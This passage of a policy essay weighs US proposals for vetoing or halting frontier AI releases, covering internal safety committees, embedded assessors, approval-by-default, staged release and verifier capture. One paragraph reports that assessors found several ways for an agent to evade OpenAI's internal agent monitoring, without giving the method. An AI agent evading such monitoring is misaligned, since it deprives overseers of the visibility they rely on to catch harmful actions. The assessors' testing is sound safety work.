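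Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch bill before then, and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. The FRONTIER bill's sponsors must first settle a dispute over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but no new bill text had appeared a week later. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules.

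### Committees and assessors inside the companies

While Congress debates, the only people who can routinely stop an American frontier model before launch work for its developer or sit on its board. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on the committee's role. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its members have some distance from the sales staff, but they are still directors of the organisation that controls the company. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release.

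Such a committee works only if staff bring releases to it. OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. It acknowledged this after The New York Times reported the claim in 2024. The UK housing ministry's contractors similarly avoided surveillance approval by never applying for it.

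In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more permanent access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026) followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

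Comparing embedded assessors to bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank, and the bank cannot end the visit. The company invites embedded assessors in, and although they can warn and publish, it can still go ahead with the release.

Publishing has some effect. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. Some training runs had no monitoring when the tests began, but OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The assessors achieved this without a veto, perhaps because the fix was cheap and did not delay a product. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor objects to a launch. The FRONTIER bill would help in that case by requiring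 a verifier with similar access to take its most serious objections to an official who could act on them.

### Four ways to join the two

A government can give the authoriser a short deadline and let the release proceed if the deadline passes. American drug companies can already start human trials 30 days after filing a plan, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The rule protects developers from a slow or understaffed authoriser, but it also lets a release proceed without a decision if the authoriser is late.

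Whether approval by default matters depends on whether someone can undo the release. In the earlier invented open-weights example, a 30-day veto prevented $500 million of harm on average and cost $398 million. Suppose the authoriser finishes only 70% of its reviews in time and the other releases go ahead unexamined. The harm prevented falls to $350 million but the cost falls only to about $369 million, so the veto is no longer worthwhile. If unfinished reviews instead continued for an average of 15 more days, the cost would rise to $443 million and the veto would still prevent the full $500 million of harm. Approval by default therefore suits hosted models, which a reviewer can still suspend, but the release of weights should wait until the authoriser has decided.

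**Requiring permission in stages** reduces the cost of waiting. A developer could give a model to vetted partners at once, open a hosted service when the authoriser agrees, and publish weights only after a further decision. In the hosted example, the veto cost $398 million and prevented $290 million of harm. If partners captured half the value of the model during the 30 days, the cost would fall to $248 million. If a dangerous model could do 5% of its harm through those partners before the authoriser caught it, the benefit would fall to $265 million, still slightly more than the cost.

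The partner stage also produces evidence about real use that laboratory tests cannot supply. The White House's handling of GPT-5.6 followed this pattern, but officials never published what they wanted to learn before allowing the next stage. Without such criteria, staged permission only delays wider release while giving favoured customers early access.

Conditional approval suits cases in which the authoriser is unsure about one kind of use. It could approve a hosted model on condition that the developer reports serious misuse within 72 hours, keeps logs, and returns after six months with the results. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner did something similar when he let CSIS keep a dataset for one year instead of five. But the condition needs an automatic penalty, such as permission that expires if the report doesn't arrive. Otherwise the reviewer has to decide whether to withdraw a popular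 product over missing paperwork, and probably won't.

The last design allows releases without prior approval but lets officials issue emergency orders that lapse unless renewed, as the FRONTIER bill would. With an expiry date, an order ends if officials do nothing, and a Secretary who wants to extend it has to look at the facts again. The Kill Switch bill's sponsors mention no expiry, which is a serious omission for a power that could close a company's main business. But an order could also lapse while the danger remains, because the staff who understood it have left or officials have tired of the dispute. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for letting a final order expire would make it harder to drop one quietly.

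A sensible law might combine these designs by letting developers release hosted models in stages with short deadlines, requiring explicit approval before they release model weights, and keeping an emergency power to address anything the authoriser missed.

### Objections and replies

Verifiers may come to serve the companies they check. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer chooses its own verifier, so strict verifiers could lose business to lenient ones. Boeing employees had a similar conflict of interest when they checked the 737 MAX.

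The bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the company failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits, even after a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

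A better reply is to change who picks and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. The second group of auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories then polluted less. AI verifiers judge something much vaguer than factory emissions, so their work would be harder to recheck, but Commerce could assign and pay them in the same way.

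Political retaliation is the more worrying danger after 2026, when the administration suspended Anthropic's models during an open dispute with the company. The FRONTIER bill gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whom the president can fire at any time. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but appoints that official and can overrule them. The bill lets courts hear early claims that the Act is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether they could also hear an early claim that a particular order punished a company for its politics. A company making that claim might have to wait for a final order that never comes.

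Supporters can correctly reply that officials have already shown they will act without such a law, and that written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress are improvements on a letter sent on a Friday evening. But neither point justifies the 45-day gap, which could be fixed simply by following the UK's approach to urgent warrants. A judge with access to classified evidence could review each provisional order within three working days and cancel it if the reasons were inadequate. The Secretary could still act at once in a real emergency.

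The free speech objection is strongest against a veto because a veto restrains a release in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to carry the burden of proof, hold a film only briefly, and ensure a prompt court decision. The FRONTIER bill puts the burden of proof on the government and arguably keeps the hold brief, but it does not ensure a prompt court decision. In 1999, a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing of encryption source code as an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

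Defenders of AI licensing answer that the government would regulate what a model can do, such as break into a network, not the opinions it expresses. That answer might succeed for a rule about cyber skills, because the Supreme Court has since accepted looser procedures for permits that don't depend on content. It would be much harder to defend a review of a model's "alignment" with American interests, which is how Howard Lutnick described the government's work on Fable.

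Newcomers can't afford the lawyers and verifiers that large companies can. The FRONTIER bill mostly addresses this through its thresholds, since a developer with less than $5 billion in revenue needs no verifier. But a small company whose model fell below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be outside the bill entirely, including its emergency power, however dangerous the model was. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, although dangerous capabilities will probably take less computing power to produce each year. Congress could limit the paperwork to the largest firms but apply the emergency power to any model that meets the test for catastrophic risk.
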